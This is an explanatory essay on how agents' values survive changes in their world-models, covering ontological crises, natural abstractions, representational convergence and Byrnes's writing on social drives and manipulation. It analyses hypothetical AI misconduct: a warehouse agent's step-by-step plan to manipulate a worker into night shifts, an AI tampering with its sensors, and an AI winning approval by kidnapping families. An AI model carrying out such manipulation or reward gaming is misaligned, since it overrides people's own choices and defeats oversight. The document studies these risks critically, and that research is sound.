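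Joe Carlsmith answers Lewis in an essay from a series on artificial intelligence and control over the future. He thinks people who understand where their values came from can still use those values to make decisions. If the conditioners considered making everyone love cruelty instead of joy, they could refuse because it would fill the world with cruelty, which they don't want. Lewis would object that they are using their love of joy to decide whether to keep it. Carlsmith replies that if there is no Tao, people have always had to judge their values using their values, and science only makes this harder to ignore. Street says much the same about reflection.

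Lewis also wrote as though treating something as mere nature turns it into mere nature. He observed that we don't see a tree as beautiful while we are cutting it into beams. Carlsmith points out that the tree stays beautiful until the logger cuts it down, even if the logger stops noticing, and especially if beauty is as objective as Lewis believed. He accepts that failing to notice is a real danger, because people who can't see the value of something won't protect it. But people can believe that trees and cows are entirely physical and still be tree-huggers or vegetarians.

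Lewis thought that people whose values the conditioners had chosen would be slaves. Carlsmith disagrees. He argues that if you learned a powerful being had created you because you would come to have your present goals, you would be just as free as before to leave your job and join the circus. Likewise, Graham's love would still be his own if someone had designed it. Carlsmith distinguishes creating someone with chosen values from changing the mind of an existing person who objects, which he regards as a kind of tyranny in most cases.

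Carlsmith also accuses Lewis of arguing from fear. Even if living without objective values would be terrible, that doesn't show that they exist. Carlsmith doesn't rule them out, though, and thinks people should remain able to notice them if they do exist.

His reply shows that explaining values needn't destroy them, but the reply depends on people still having those values. If the conditioners had already stopped caring about others, they would judge by whatever values they had left, and might see nothing wrong with spreading cruelty.

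### Predictions about conduct

Whether evolutionary explanations make people care less is a question for psychologists. Lewis expected the explanation of values to leave people with little but their appetites. Ruse and Wilson expected morality to keep its power even when people understood its material basis. They also predicted that bigotry would decline, because no group could keep believing that it alone possessed revealed truth. They did not test this prediction.

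In the experiments on free will, short texts arguing against it had no clear effect on conduct, which is a reason to be wary of both predictions. A short text about the evolution of altruism might have just as little effect, though the subjects differ enough that the results may not carry over.

A good experiment on this question would check what participants concluded from the text. Kin selection explains how genes for self-sacrifice can spread when the sacrifice benefits relatives who carry the same genes. It does not imply that a father who sits up all night with his child is secretly pursuing his own advantage, and Ruse and Wilson deny that people help only when they can calculate a genetic return. A student who concluded that all kindness is disguised selfishness might well give less to charity, but the cause would be a mistake about biology.

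## What happens to an agent's values when its model of the world changes?

When an agent's model of the world changes, the new model can leave out the thing the agent cares about. This didn't happen to Graham when he read the article about the origins of parental love. His picture of the world still included his daughter, so he still knew whom he loved.

In 2012 the computer engineer Wei Dai imagined a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains everyday objects such as coins, sofas and people, and its designers wrote its goal in terms of those objects. Then a prankster replaces the model with one based on modern particle physics. The new model is more accurate, but it contains only particles. The part of the program that scores outcomes needs a list of objects with shapes and colours as input. Without that list, it returns an error and the robot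 crashes.

Peter de Blanc named this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's ontology is the set of things its model treats as existing, and its utility function is the rule that assigns a value to each possible state of the world. If the agent adopts a new ontology but its utility function still refers to the old one, the agent can no longer tell which outcomes are good.

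An agent that crashes when its model of the world changes does little harm, but Arbital's online article *Ontology identification problem* describes one that carries on. Its designers want it to make as much diamond as possible. They define diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and they let the agent consider only worlds in which atoms are the smallest things. Our world isn't like that, so the agent settles on the simplest such world that fits its observations. In that world, an enormous computer built from atoms simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the imaginary world outside the simulation and ignores the real diamonds around it. An agent that cared about people only if they were basic items in its physics might ignore actual people in the same way.

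### Carrying a goal into a new model

Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent senses, since a camera produces the same kind of picture whatever the agent believes about physics. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, not the pictures, and because the agent might tamper with its sensors. For example, the coin robot could tape a photograph of coins over its camera.

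He proposes translating the goal instead. He describes each model as a finite set of states, with tables that give the likely effect of each action and what the agent would sense in each state. A computer then searches for two maps, one from the new states to the old and one back. A map can split a state, for instance matching half of it with one state and half with another.

Good maps let each model stand in for the other. The agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action will do, translate the answer back, and get nearly what the new model predicts directly. The reverse should work too, and so should predictions about what the agent will sense. De Blanc adds up all the mismatches and looks for the maps that make the total as small as possible. The old values then carry over as an average:

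value of a new state = sum over old states of (share of the new state matched with that old state) × (value of that old state)

His example is a robot that believes its corridor is four squares long, then discovers that it has five. The robot can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The program matched the new middle square almost equally with old squares 2 and 3 (0.503 and 0.496). The table shows the results for three goals, with values rounded.

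| New square | Matching old square | Goal: stand at the right end | Goal: stand on old square 3 | Goal: the further right the better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Half 2, half 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

De Blanc considered only the first goal, for which the map gives the obvious answer. Applying the same map to the other two goals gives some arbitrary results.

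Old square 3 was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, and no square in the longer corridor is both. The map gives full value to new square 4, which is one step from the right end. That is correct if the owner wanted the robot beside a door at that end. But if the robot's charger is two steps from the left end, the robot should stand on new square 3, which gets only half that value. The method produces the same map in both cases, because the search for maps doesn't use the goal or the reason for it.

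The last goal gives one point for each square further right. In the old corridor, a robot on a middle square had no preference between staying put and tossing a coin to move one square left or right. In the new corridor, it prefers the toss on square 4, where staying is worth 2 points and the toss is worth 2.25 on average. On square 2 it prefers to stay, because staying is worth 1 point and the toss averages only 0.75. These attitudes to risk were not part of the original goal, but result from matching the new corridor's five squares to the old corridor's four.

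The computer search also found several solutions, and de Blanc reported the best from ten runs. He calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. A model of a house in terms of particles would be very large.

### How people have avoided the crisis

People have learned particle physics without losing interest in each other or in money. Dai thinks this is because they never really switched models. In everyday life they divide the world into Self, Other People and Dumb Matter, and treat all three as basic. Someone's pain is then like a label attached to that person, though physics has no such labels. People consult physics for a particular purpose and then go back to the everyday model. Dai thinks this is rather clever, because nobody has had to work out which movements of particles amount to pain. The man's brother does much the same when he looks up sleeplessness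 in his textbook and then rings the man to ask how he slept.

*Ontological Crisis*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example of such a crisis. Dai disagrees, arguing that a world of gods, selves, other people and inanimate matter is very similar to the same world without the gods, and that neither is much like a world of particles. If he is right, the experiments on free will didn't test an ontological crisis either. Students who read that free will is an illusion still thought about people, but believed something different about them. Their behavior is therefore poor evidence of how an agent would behave if its model no longer contained people.

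Dai doubts that the human solution would still work if minds could be copied or merged. Suppose someone scanned the man's brain and ran a thousand copies of him on computers. The brother's everyday model has one entry for the man, so the brother would have to decide whether that entry now covered all the copies, and whether a thousand sleepless copies were a thousand times as bad as one. If several minds merged into a group with no clear boundaries, he couldn't count the people in it. Even a complete physical description of these cases wouldn't settle whom he should care about.

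Dai points out that evolution put our everyday model of the world together piecemeal, so there may be no principled way to transfer our values to an accurate one. If so, he says, some existential despair would be legitimate. He also sees some hope that a single general method could solve many such moral problems at once.

### Made of parts, or not there at all

Some of the despair comes from treating things made of parts as if they didn't exist. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* imagines people who value warmth for its own sake, as we value our friends' happiness. They discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Their bathwater is as warm as ever, and they have only learned what its warmth consists of, so they needn't conclude that the universe contains no heat. The article recommends that when something we value turns out to be made of parts, we normally go on valuing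 it under its new description.

When our model of the world changes, our feelings may not change with it. According to the article, emotions respond automatically to the picture of the world we are born with, so imagining fast-moving particles doesn't make anyone feel warm. The same might explain why people's movements stopped looking like actions to Malcolm when he thought about nerve impulses, since he had switched to a picture that his feelings weren't built to respond to.

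Caloric was a different case. Scientists once thought heat was an invisible fluid called caloric, but no such fluid exists. Someone who had decided that caloric made warmth valuable could transfer that value to the nearest real thing, perhaps electricity, or stop valuing warmth. The article argues for a third option, returning to the liking for warmth that came before the theory and attaching it to what heat really is. Someone who says he cares about other people because they have souls, and then stops believing in souls, could likewise return to the care that came before that explanation. If Johnston is right that ordinary concern never depended on a theory of the self, he would still have that concern to return to.

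Even when a thing clearly has parts, we may have to decide what counts as an example of it. *Ontology identification problem* compares two such decisions. Once the diamond-making agent learns about neutrons, it must decide whether to count carbon-14, which is heavier than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. We face a similar question about whether chimpanzees count as people. Their brains are built much like ours but have a smaller frontal cortex, and they don't use language as we do. If "person" comes to mean a certain arrangement of brain parts and abilities, we still have to decide which of them matter, and measuring a chimpanzee's frontal cortex won't settle how large it must be.

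Logic doesn't require anyone to keep the old value either. According to the article on warmth, an agent that values the motion of particles as it once valued heat and an agent that has lost all interest in warmth are both consistent. Neither could argue the other out of its position. The article's advice is for someone who is still undecided and has feelings about warmth that they could lose.

### Would different minds find the same concepts?

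An agent could carry its care for people into a new model of the world much more easily if that model still contained people. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, has proposed a reason to expect that it would, called the natural abstraction hypothesis. He explained its three parts in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview: many kinds of mind in our world will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts, these are mostly the concepts humans use, and they summarise the information that still matters at a distance.

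A water bottle contains far more atoms than anyone could track, but six numbers give its position and orientation. Almost nothing else about its atoms affects anything across the room, so any mind that deals with bottles would do well to keep those six numbers and ignore the rest. Wentworth also points to babies, who can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. There are so many ways to sort pictures into apples and non-apples that babies couldn't do this unless they already had some idea of which groupings were likely to have names.

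He argues that this matters for values because people care about things in their own models of the world. Quantum fields existed long before anyone had a concept of them, so human values can't originally have been about quantum fields.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved a theorem about translating concepts between two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different concepts. Their standard example is temperature, which meets two conditions. If you divide a gas at equilibrium into large chunks, you can work out the temperature from any one chunk, and once you know the temperature, you learn nothing more about one chunk by examining another. A concept that meets both conditions can always be worked out from the other agent's concepts, provided those concepts account for everything the observations have in common, but a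 concept that doesn't meet them has no such guarantee.

The man's low mood might come fairly close. His brother can detect it from a phone call, and his psychiatrist from an appointment. But the call and the appointment have more in common than his mood, such as what Graham did to him, so the second condition holds only roughly. Wentworth and Lorell extend the theorem to approximate cases but acknowledge that for some sets of observations, no concept qualifies.

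*Natural Abstractions*, a review by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner of the theory, objects that the results depend on how someone divides up the world. If two particles are always on the same side of a point, each particle's position tells you which side the other is on. But a physicist could equally describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and those two quantities share no information. Two minds could also have the same information in forms that neither could translate for the other, much as an encrypted letter contains its message but is useless to someone without the key. The reviewers also found that no theorem yet showed that different minds would converge, so the hypothesis has to rely mainly on other evidence.

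Two agents could agree completely about concepts and still value different things. The two consistent agents in Arbital's example both know what heat is, but only one wants it. Similarly, the men who wrote to the widow understood loneliness well enough to exploit it.

Shared concepts would be more useful to an agent that already cared about people, because its new model would contain something its care could apply to. But the agent would still need a way to apply it. The coin robot would crash even if its new model grouped particles into coins, because its program would still search for coins in the old format.

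### Are AI models' representations becoming more human?

A neural network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Researchers can compare two networks by checking whether they represent the same pairs of items as similar, or compare a network with a person by checking how well its representations match the person's brain activity or judgements. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which predicts that as AI models become more capable, their representations will converge on a shared model of reality.

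Several comparisons with people point towards convergence. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) compared more than 600 models with human brain activity. Better-performing models matched the brain more closely, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. These correlations measure how closely the match rose with performance, so a model could follow the trend and still match the brain poorly. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) likewise found that better vision models were more similar to one another and to the human visual cortex.

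Size may explain some of this, because larger models usually have longer lists of numbers, which makes them easier to fit to almost any data. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, describes a study that corrected for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design. After the correction, larger models no longer matched the brain better, and the contribution of training may even have shrunk with size. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) compared language models with people's judgements of similarity. There too, the widths of certain layers predicted the match better than a model's overall size did.

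*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that comparisons between AI models have a similar flaw. Some measures of similarity give wider networks higher scores even when the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which favours deeper networks because more layers give more chances of a high score by luck. To estimate how much similarity arises by chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items, so that one network's representation of a dog might be paired with another's of a teapot.

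Correcting for chance largely removed the convergence on overall structure. The networks still matched on which items were nearest neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. Chance affects neighbour overlap much less. If each of 1,001 items has ten nearest neighbours, two unrelated networks will share only about 1 per cent of them. The distinction could matter for care, because two models might both place a crying child closest to other crying children but differ in how far they place crying children from talking dolls.

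The correction is itself disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best match over many layers can make the overall convergence disappear, so they regard the question as open.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that training can make language models less alike. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical structure, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained models 0.612. Much of the similarity between models may therefore come from their common design. But the comparison used a measure that Gröger and colleagues had found to be inflated, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

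Where models do resemble people, their training data may be the reason. Models learn mostly from text people wrote and photographs people took, so they could pick up human concepts even if a mind with other sources of information would not. Wentworth's hypothesis covers such minds too, and comparing models trained on human data can't test that part of it.

Tests of behaviour also give mixed results. *CogGym* (2026) compared people's answers with those of AI models in a large collection of psychology experiments. Among models with public weights, larger ones answered more like people (the correlation between size and similarity was 0.81 for text and video, and 0.73 for images). But in 94 per cent of the experiments, other people's answers still predicted people's answers better than the models did.

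Training a model to please people can work against this trend. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* that training on human preferences can make a model's answers less like a person's, because people don't necessarily prefer the answers they would give themselves. Putting more weight on preferences in training made the model less likely to answer as a person would.

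## Would a superhuman agent with human-like social instincts still care about people it could predict?

Suppose a man works in a warehouse, packing boxes from seven until three, and gets home in time to eat with his family. Some years from now, an artificial agent takes over as manager. Its designers have given it social instincts modelled on human ones, so it likes people to be happy and dislikes seeing them suffer. It can also predict the staff far better than they can predict one another.

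On Byrnes's account, the brother feels sorry for the man alone in his kitchen because a learned signal marks the thought as being about a person. If the agent's sympathy works the same way, better prediction might disable it:

1. The agent's care responds to a learned representation of people as people.
2. An agent that predicts people much better than humans do will plan with other representations of them.
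3. Those representations don't set off its care.
4. Its care therefore stops limiting what it plans.

A superhuman agent could keep the concept of a person and feel kindly whenever it used the concept, but rarely use it to make plans. This differs from an ontological crisis, in which an agent's new model of the world no longer includes the thing it valued.

### Wanting without a cause

Byrnes works on how to give good motives to a brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence whose learning and motivation resemble a brain's. He hoped to define manipulation precisely enough that such an agent could avoid it. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, published in May 2026, he argues that the everyday notion of manipulation can't supply that definition because it depends on a false picture of free will. He thinks the notion of corrigibility,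 an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, has the same problem.

We often treat our feelings as properties of things, for example when we call a nappy disgusting. Byrnes thinks we do this with surprise too. We can't predict exactly what an animal or a person will do next, and we come to see that unpredictability as a force inside them. Sometimes we can predict the result but not the details. When someone drinks coffee, we don't know exactly how her hand will move, but we know the coffee will reach her mouth. We say she wants the coffee, and we picture that desire as starting in her, with no earlier cause.

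We picture ourselves in the same way and call it free will. Discovering a cause behind a choice then seems to make the choice less free. Byrnes gives the example of feeling like a puppet of the hormone that an empty stomach releases.

Byrnes argues that our ideas about manipulation rest on picturing actions as beginning in a person's will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it, we trace both the act and the blame back through Ahmed to Bob and stop there. But Bob's wishes have causes too, and an agent that could see those causes would have no special reason to stop at Bob. Byrnes concludes that the better an agent can model people, the less sense it makes for the agent to ask whether it is manipulating them or letting them choose for themselves. He suspects that very capable agents will increasingly see people in a similar way to how someone balancing a pile of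 rocks sees the rocks, without wondering whether to let them fulfil themselves.

Byrnes may be right about how many people think, though he says this way of thinking is partly specific to mainstream Western culture. It doesn't follow that manipulation needs an uncaused will. One commenter described deception without mentioning free will. One party gives another false beliefs, and the second then acts in a way that serves the first. Byrnes replied that a sound definition might exist, but that we can't take one for granted as we can with socks. The commenter's definition works well for lies but doesn't explain what is wrong with changing someone's wishes by telling him carefully chosen truths.

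Being predictable doesn't seem to remove a person's claim to choose, either. A woman married for thirty years may know exactly what her husband will order in a restaurant and still think he should order it himself. Byrnes could answer that she predicts him from his tastes and rarely thinks about what caused them. If so, how the agent predicts people matters more than how accurately it predicts them.

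### The engineer and the moon

People get by with many mistaken pictures of the world. For example, the moon seems to follow Byrnes at night because his visual sense puts it at the wrong distance. He could take a job at NASA calculating the moon's true course, and it would still seem to follow him home. The mistake would do no harm, because at work he would ignore the illusion and rely on physics, diagrams and trajectories he had studied.

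This separation makes the mistake harmless for the engineer, but it would make the agent dangerous. The agent might still feel that the warehouse staff make free choices, yet plan with a more accurate model in which the question of manipulation never arises. Another commenter pointed out a related danger, that an agent might use a rough outline of a plan to judge whether it was manipulative, but a much more detailed model to judge how well it served the agent's goals.

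Byrnes also isn't reassured by people who become very good at influencing others. He thinks most of them take full advantage of the skill and describe what they do as counsel or inspiring leadership.

### Kindness without respect

A toothache hurts just as much when we know its cause. La Mettrie thought a machine could suffer, and an agent with an accurate model of people would normally need to track their pain, since pain affects what they do. Byrnes's argument therefore gives little direct reason to think the agent would stop caring how people feel.

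Being able to predict people threatens respect for their choices more directly than it threatens concern for their welfare. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, published later in 2026, Byrnes considers giving an AGI two of the drives he finds in people. He thinks the first, Sympathy Reward, might by itself lead a powerful agent to make people happy by strapping them to tables and keeping them on heroin. He therefore adds Approval Reward, the pleasure of being liked, which in humans develops into pride in one's own character, respect for other people's preferences, and a wish to follow social norms. If the agent stopped seeing people as choosing anything, Approval Reward would do much less to make it respect their preferences. It might then treat everyone as the parents in Darwall's example treat their daughter, with real concern for their welfare but little regard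 for their authority over their own lives.

A very good predictor would find it difficult to respect people even if nobody had ever believed in an uncaused will. People often don't know what they want until they have talked it over. A human adviser can leave the outcome open, partly because she can't foresee it. The agent would know which wish was likely to follow from each thing it could say, and from saying nothing, so it could hardly avoid knowing which one it was encouraging.

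### A plan for the night shift

Suppose the warehouse needs more people at night. The man has refused to work nights because he wants to have dinner with his family. The agent could draw up a six-month plan to change his mind. The percentages below are invented.

| Step | If the agent thinks of him as a person | If it thinks of him as a system to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | He has said no and given his reason | 5 per cent chance of accepting nights |
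| Give him duller work by day | Wears him down | Chance rises to 30 per cent |
| Send messages about money when he is tired | Exploits his worries | Chance rises to 70 per cent |
| Put him with a friendly night crew for two shifts | Lets him try it, but hides why | Chance rises to 90 per cent |
| Outcome | He now wants what the agent wanted him to want | He accepts, and his average mood is slightly better |

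If the agent thinks of the man as a person, it can imagine him finding out and despising it, so its wish for approval counts against the plan. The last column contains no refusal to override and no one who might find out. Sympathy gives the agent little reason to reject the plan in either case, because the man ends up slightly happier. He will spend fewer evenings with his family, but if he no longer minds, a forecast of his mood won't show any loss.

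### Manipulation without free will

The agent might avoid this plan if it had a definition of manipulation that didn't depend on free will. In 2024 Max Harms proposed a stopgap that compares a person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, and penalises the AI for any difference. Byrnes objected that plain facts can change what people want. Harms answered that he meant people's basic values, not their plans. If the AI tells someone that a shop is closed, they change their plan to go there, but harrowing stories about pigs might change how much they care about pigs. By this test, the agent could tell the man that his morning bus no longer runs, but it couldn't try to make dinner with his family matter less to him. Harms admitted that the rule would also discourage good influences, even a conversation about the history of philosophy.

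Another reply to the essay was about whether people would regard the way their values changed as legitimate. Many people avoid heroin even though they know they would want more after trying it. The man might accept a change of heart that came from trying a few night shifts and enjoying the company, but he would probably reject one that came from messages timed for when he was tired.

Jacob Cannell suggested a different goal in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). He thinks a safe AI doesn't need to know people's values in detail, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more options. The AI could therefore aim to increase people's empowerment, which a common formula defines as:

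empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of I(actions; later state of the world)

*I* stands for mutual information, or how much you learn about one thing by knowing the other. A prisoner has little empowerment, because tomorrow will be much the same whatever he does today. The formula covers every way someone might choose, so the agent's knowledge of what the prisoner will choose doesn't reduce his empowerment.

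But the formula treats a person as a black box that could do anything. Cannell notes that some sequence of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency if you typed it now, so by this measure you practically have the money already. He suggests counting only the actions that a person could realistically work out. The agent would then have to decide which actions those are, counting more than the one thing the man is going to type but less than everything he could physically type.

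Cannell describes an early test of a similar idea by Franzmeyer and colleagues. In a simple grid world, an artificial assistant learned to open doors for another agent and get out of its way, without knowing that agent's goals. But when the assistant planned only a short way ahead, it blocked the other agent from entering a tunnel because the agent would have fewer options there.

The night-shift plan reveals a more serious gap, because it would change the man's wishes without changing his options. He could still ask for days whenever he liked. When Byrnes complained that Cannell had dismissed the problem of manipulation too quickly, Cannell replied that empowering people doesn't rule out manipulating them, and that manipulation might sometimes be the best way to increase their long-term potential. He said any approach to AI alignment would face this trade-off, as parents do with their children.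 That may be true, but then empowerment doesn't provide the missing respect.

Wentworth gave Byrnes a more abstract reason for hope. He suggested that a general intelligence probably works by dividing problems into smaller ones and passing them to parts of itself. A part working on one subproblem could often make progress by taking over the parts working on others. If this happened all the time, the system could never solve anything complicated, so every powerful intelligence must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another. The solution might be much the same in every mind, which would give manipulation a precise meaning after all. Wentworth admits that his argument gives no details of the solution.

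Byrnes doubts that minds contain such separate parts. Someone drying a sweater won't shrink it in a hot dryer, because he still remembers that he wants to look nice in it. Wentworth answered that people do get caught up in small tasks and forget what they were for. Even if Wentworth is right about minds, a rule that protects the parts of a system from one another needn't protect anyone outside it, just as a company can stop its departments from sabotaging each other and still deceive its customers.

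We can describe what is wrong with the night-shift plan in several ways without assuming an uncaused will. A good predictor could work out how the man would react if he learned everything about the plan, and his reaction has causes like any other fact about him. Byrnes still has a practical problem. He thinks he might be able to give a brain-like AGI goals that are simple or closely tied to feelings, but he doesn't know how to give it one as complicated as respecting the way people's values change.

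### Would the agent stop thinking about people?

Even a superhuman agent has limited computing power, so it would probably still represent people as people when planning, contrary to the worry's second premise. Dennett's Martian needed far more calculation than its human opponent to predict the same dinner guests. According to one reply to Byrnes's essay, the idea of an agent makes sense only to a mind with limits. Every physical machine has such limits. If the agent wanted to know how the man would spend the next ten years, starting from what he wants would probably take the least computation.

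The agent could also predict people from records of past behavior, without modeling their wishes or their particles. Records of how ten thousand packers responded to shift changes might predict the man's answer better than anything the agent knew about his family. Knowing what people want is most useful in unfamiliar situations, where nobody has records, but a manager makes the same few decisions repeatedly. The second premise is therefore most plausible for routine decisions about large numbers of people, which don't require superhuman insight.

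The agent might also predict people by simulating them. Cannell argues that most of what a mind learns about minds comes from observing itself, so it uses its model of itself as a template for others. A chess player, for example, predicts an opponent's moves by imagining what he would do in the opponent's position. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* suggests that simulating other people may itself create a weak drive to do what they want, which would explain why helping a stranger often feels nice. If so, an agent that got better at predicting people by simulating them might also care about them more.

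The men who deceived the widow understood her feelings without caring about them, which counts against this hypothesis. But their example doesn't show that someone who already cares will stop caring as he understands more. If the warehouse agent predicted the man by briefly putting itself in his place, his tiredness and worry would be part of the prediction, and the agent could sympathize with him.

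After years of watching the man, the agent might no longer need to put itself in his place to predict him. Cannell says that a mind uses itself as a template for someone else only until it has enough evidence to build a separate model of that person. Strong rock-paper-scissors players, for example, study each opponent's particular habits.

### Should its reactions keep learning?

Whether a new representation triggers the agent's care depends partly on how its gut reactions update. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes what he calls the visceral reaction updating dilemma. Suppose some system labels things for the agent during training as good or bad, or honest or dishonest, and the agent develops gut reactions to match. The designers can let these reactions keep updating or freeze them at some point.

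If the reactions keep updating, they will follow the training signal even where it no longer measures what the designers intended. Byrnes discusses this problem at length in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) and gives an extreme example. If human approval is part of the signal, an AI could get it by kidnapping people's families. The warehouse agent might learn to value staff saying in surveys that they are content, however it got them to say so.

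If the designers freeze the agent's reactions, those reactions stay attached to its current concepts, which it may replace as it learns more about the world. Byrnes suggests that in an AI whose designers have inserted a goal directly, the new concepts might start out neutral and leave the agent indifferent. It would still respond to the thought of a person, but not to the forecast it now used in that person's place. An agent with human-like social instincts might instead keep checking how those instincts respond, as people can in unfamiliar situations.

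Human sympathy seems to combine the two options. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being that offers to buy his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a planet of peaceful aliens. He has never seen these aliens and nobody would know, but he wouldn't press it. He thinks the brain's learned detector for people updates only when someone is physically present. At other times it responds without learning, so people don't unlearn compassion by thinking about those who are absent.

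An agent with human-like social instincts wouldn't stop seeing a man as a person because it had spent years working with spreadsheets. But it also wouldn't learn to see a spreadsheet row as a person. Whether it cared about the man while working with his data would depend on whether the row still made it think of him.

A commenter on the 2025 essay doubted that instincts triggered by other people's presence explain much of morality. He pointed out that for most of history few people objected to slavery, even when they saw slaves suffer every day. In his view, people learn much of their morality from culture and reasoning, and gradually come to feel what they have learned. If he is right, the agent could also come to care about people it knew only as data, by thinking about who they were.

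Byrnes finds both sides of the dilemma intuitively unacceptable, but he leans towards letting reactions keep updating, mostly because that is how things already work among humans. He would also like the first such agents to give advice before anyone uses radically new technology, which would postpone the strangest situations. But he warns that hard thinking about philosophy alone might overturn an agent's concepts.

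### Would human nature hold it back?

P. F. Strawson's claim that nobody could keep up the objective attitude towards everyone rested on the human need for ordinary relationships, so it doesn't directly apply to a mind without that need. Whether it applies to an agent with human-like instincts depends on which instincts the agent has. In Byrnes's design, the important ones are Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. He sees little use for loneliness, love or play, and would probably leave out the drives to enjoy an enemy's suffering and to pick fights. Although these omissions sound sensible, an agent that never felt lonely could take the objective attitude towards everyone without suffering the isolation that Strawson expected.

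The warehouse agent's power might also make shame a weaker restraint. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed, but the agent might know that the man would never find out. Byrnes also notices that he doesn't much mind annoying people by disagreeing with them in public when he is sure he is right, so he can't simply be afraid of disapproval. He takes pride in being honest, and he concludes that motives like this can survive great inequalities of power, though only in agents with the right kind of design.

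The worry also depends on the agent planning with its mechanistic model alone. Surgeons may think of a patient as a mechanism during an operation, but they normally ask for his consent beforehand. The agent could use its best predictive model to draw up a plan, then picture the man as a person who knew all about the plan, and drop it if he would object. It would keep both views of him so that it could make this check, which the moon engineer doesn't need because nobody would object to his predictions of where the moon is.

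The agent would have to check the night-shift plan as a whole, because each step might seem harmless by itself. Byrnes worries that a patient agent could change a society's norms in the same gradual way. In the May essay, he thought a wish to follow norms might not restrain such an agent at all. In the later one, he acknowledges that human culture drifts with nobody in charge, but argues that a single agent with foresight might notice the pattern and disapprove of it. He concludes that he was wrong to think the problem unsolvable in principle, but he doesn't know how strong each drive would need to be.

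### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

The agent may not need concepts that still apply to people it can predict perfectly. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's motives don't need to use human-like concepts, as long as they lead to safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets. By this standard, the warehouse agent could be safe without any theory of free choice if it reliably dropped plans like the one for the night shift. The essay acknowledges that familiar problems remain, such as an AI with long-term goals looking for a way to achieve them that its other principles don't forbid.

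Designers would also have to connect the agent's care to people by finding which of the AI's learned variables stand for a human being or a human being's desires. A discussion of *Reward Function Design* (December 2025) points out that mathematical proposals often skip this step, which is another instance of the symbol grounding problem.

Byrnes's favourite plan, described in his later 2026 essay, is to build an agent that resembles a truth-seeking and rather disagreeable nerd. The agent would dislike being confused, enjoy understanding things, and take pride in explaining them honestly. It would advise people and leave the decisions to them. He expects the plan to fail but thinks the alternatives are worse. Nobody has built an agent of this kind, so the plan is untested.

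The plan helps with the original worry because the agent can't try to explain something to the man without representing what he believes, so it would have to use its model of him as a thinking person. But explaining and persuading are hard to separate. Byrnes doesn't want an adviser that is indifferent to what people end up believing, because he thinks it would explain things badly. A commenter on the May essay suggested that an AI should aim for people to understand its evidence and arguments fully, rather than to reach a particular conclusion. By that standard, the agent would succeed if the man understood its explanation of why the warehouse needed people at night, even if he still said no.
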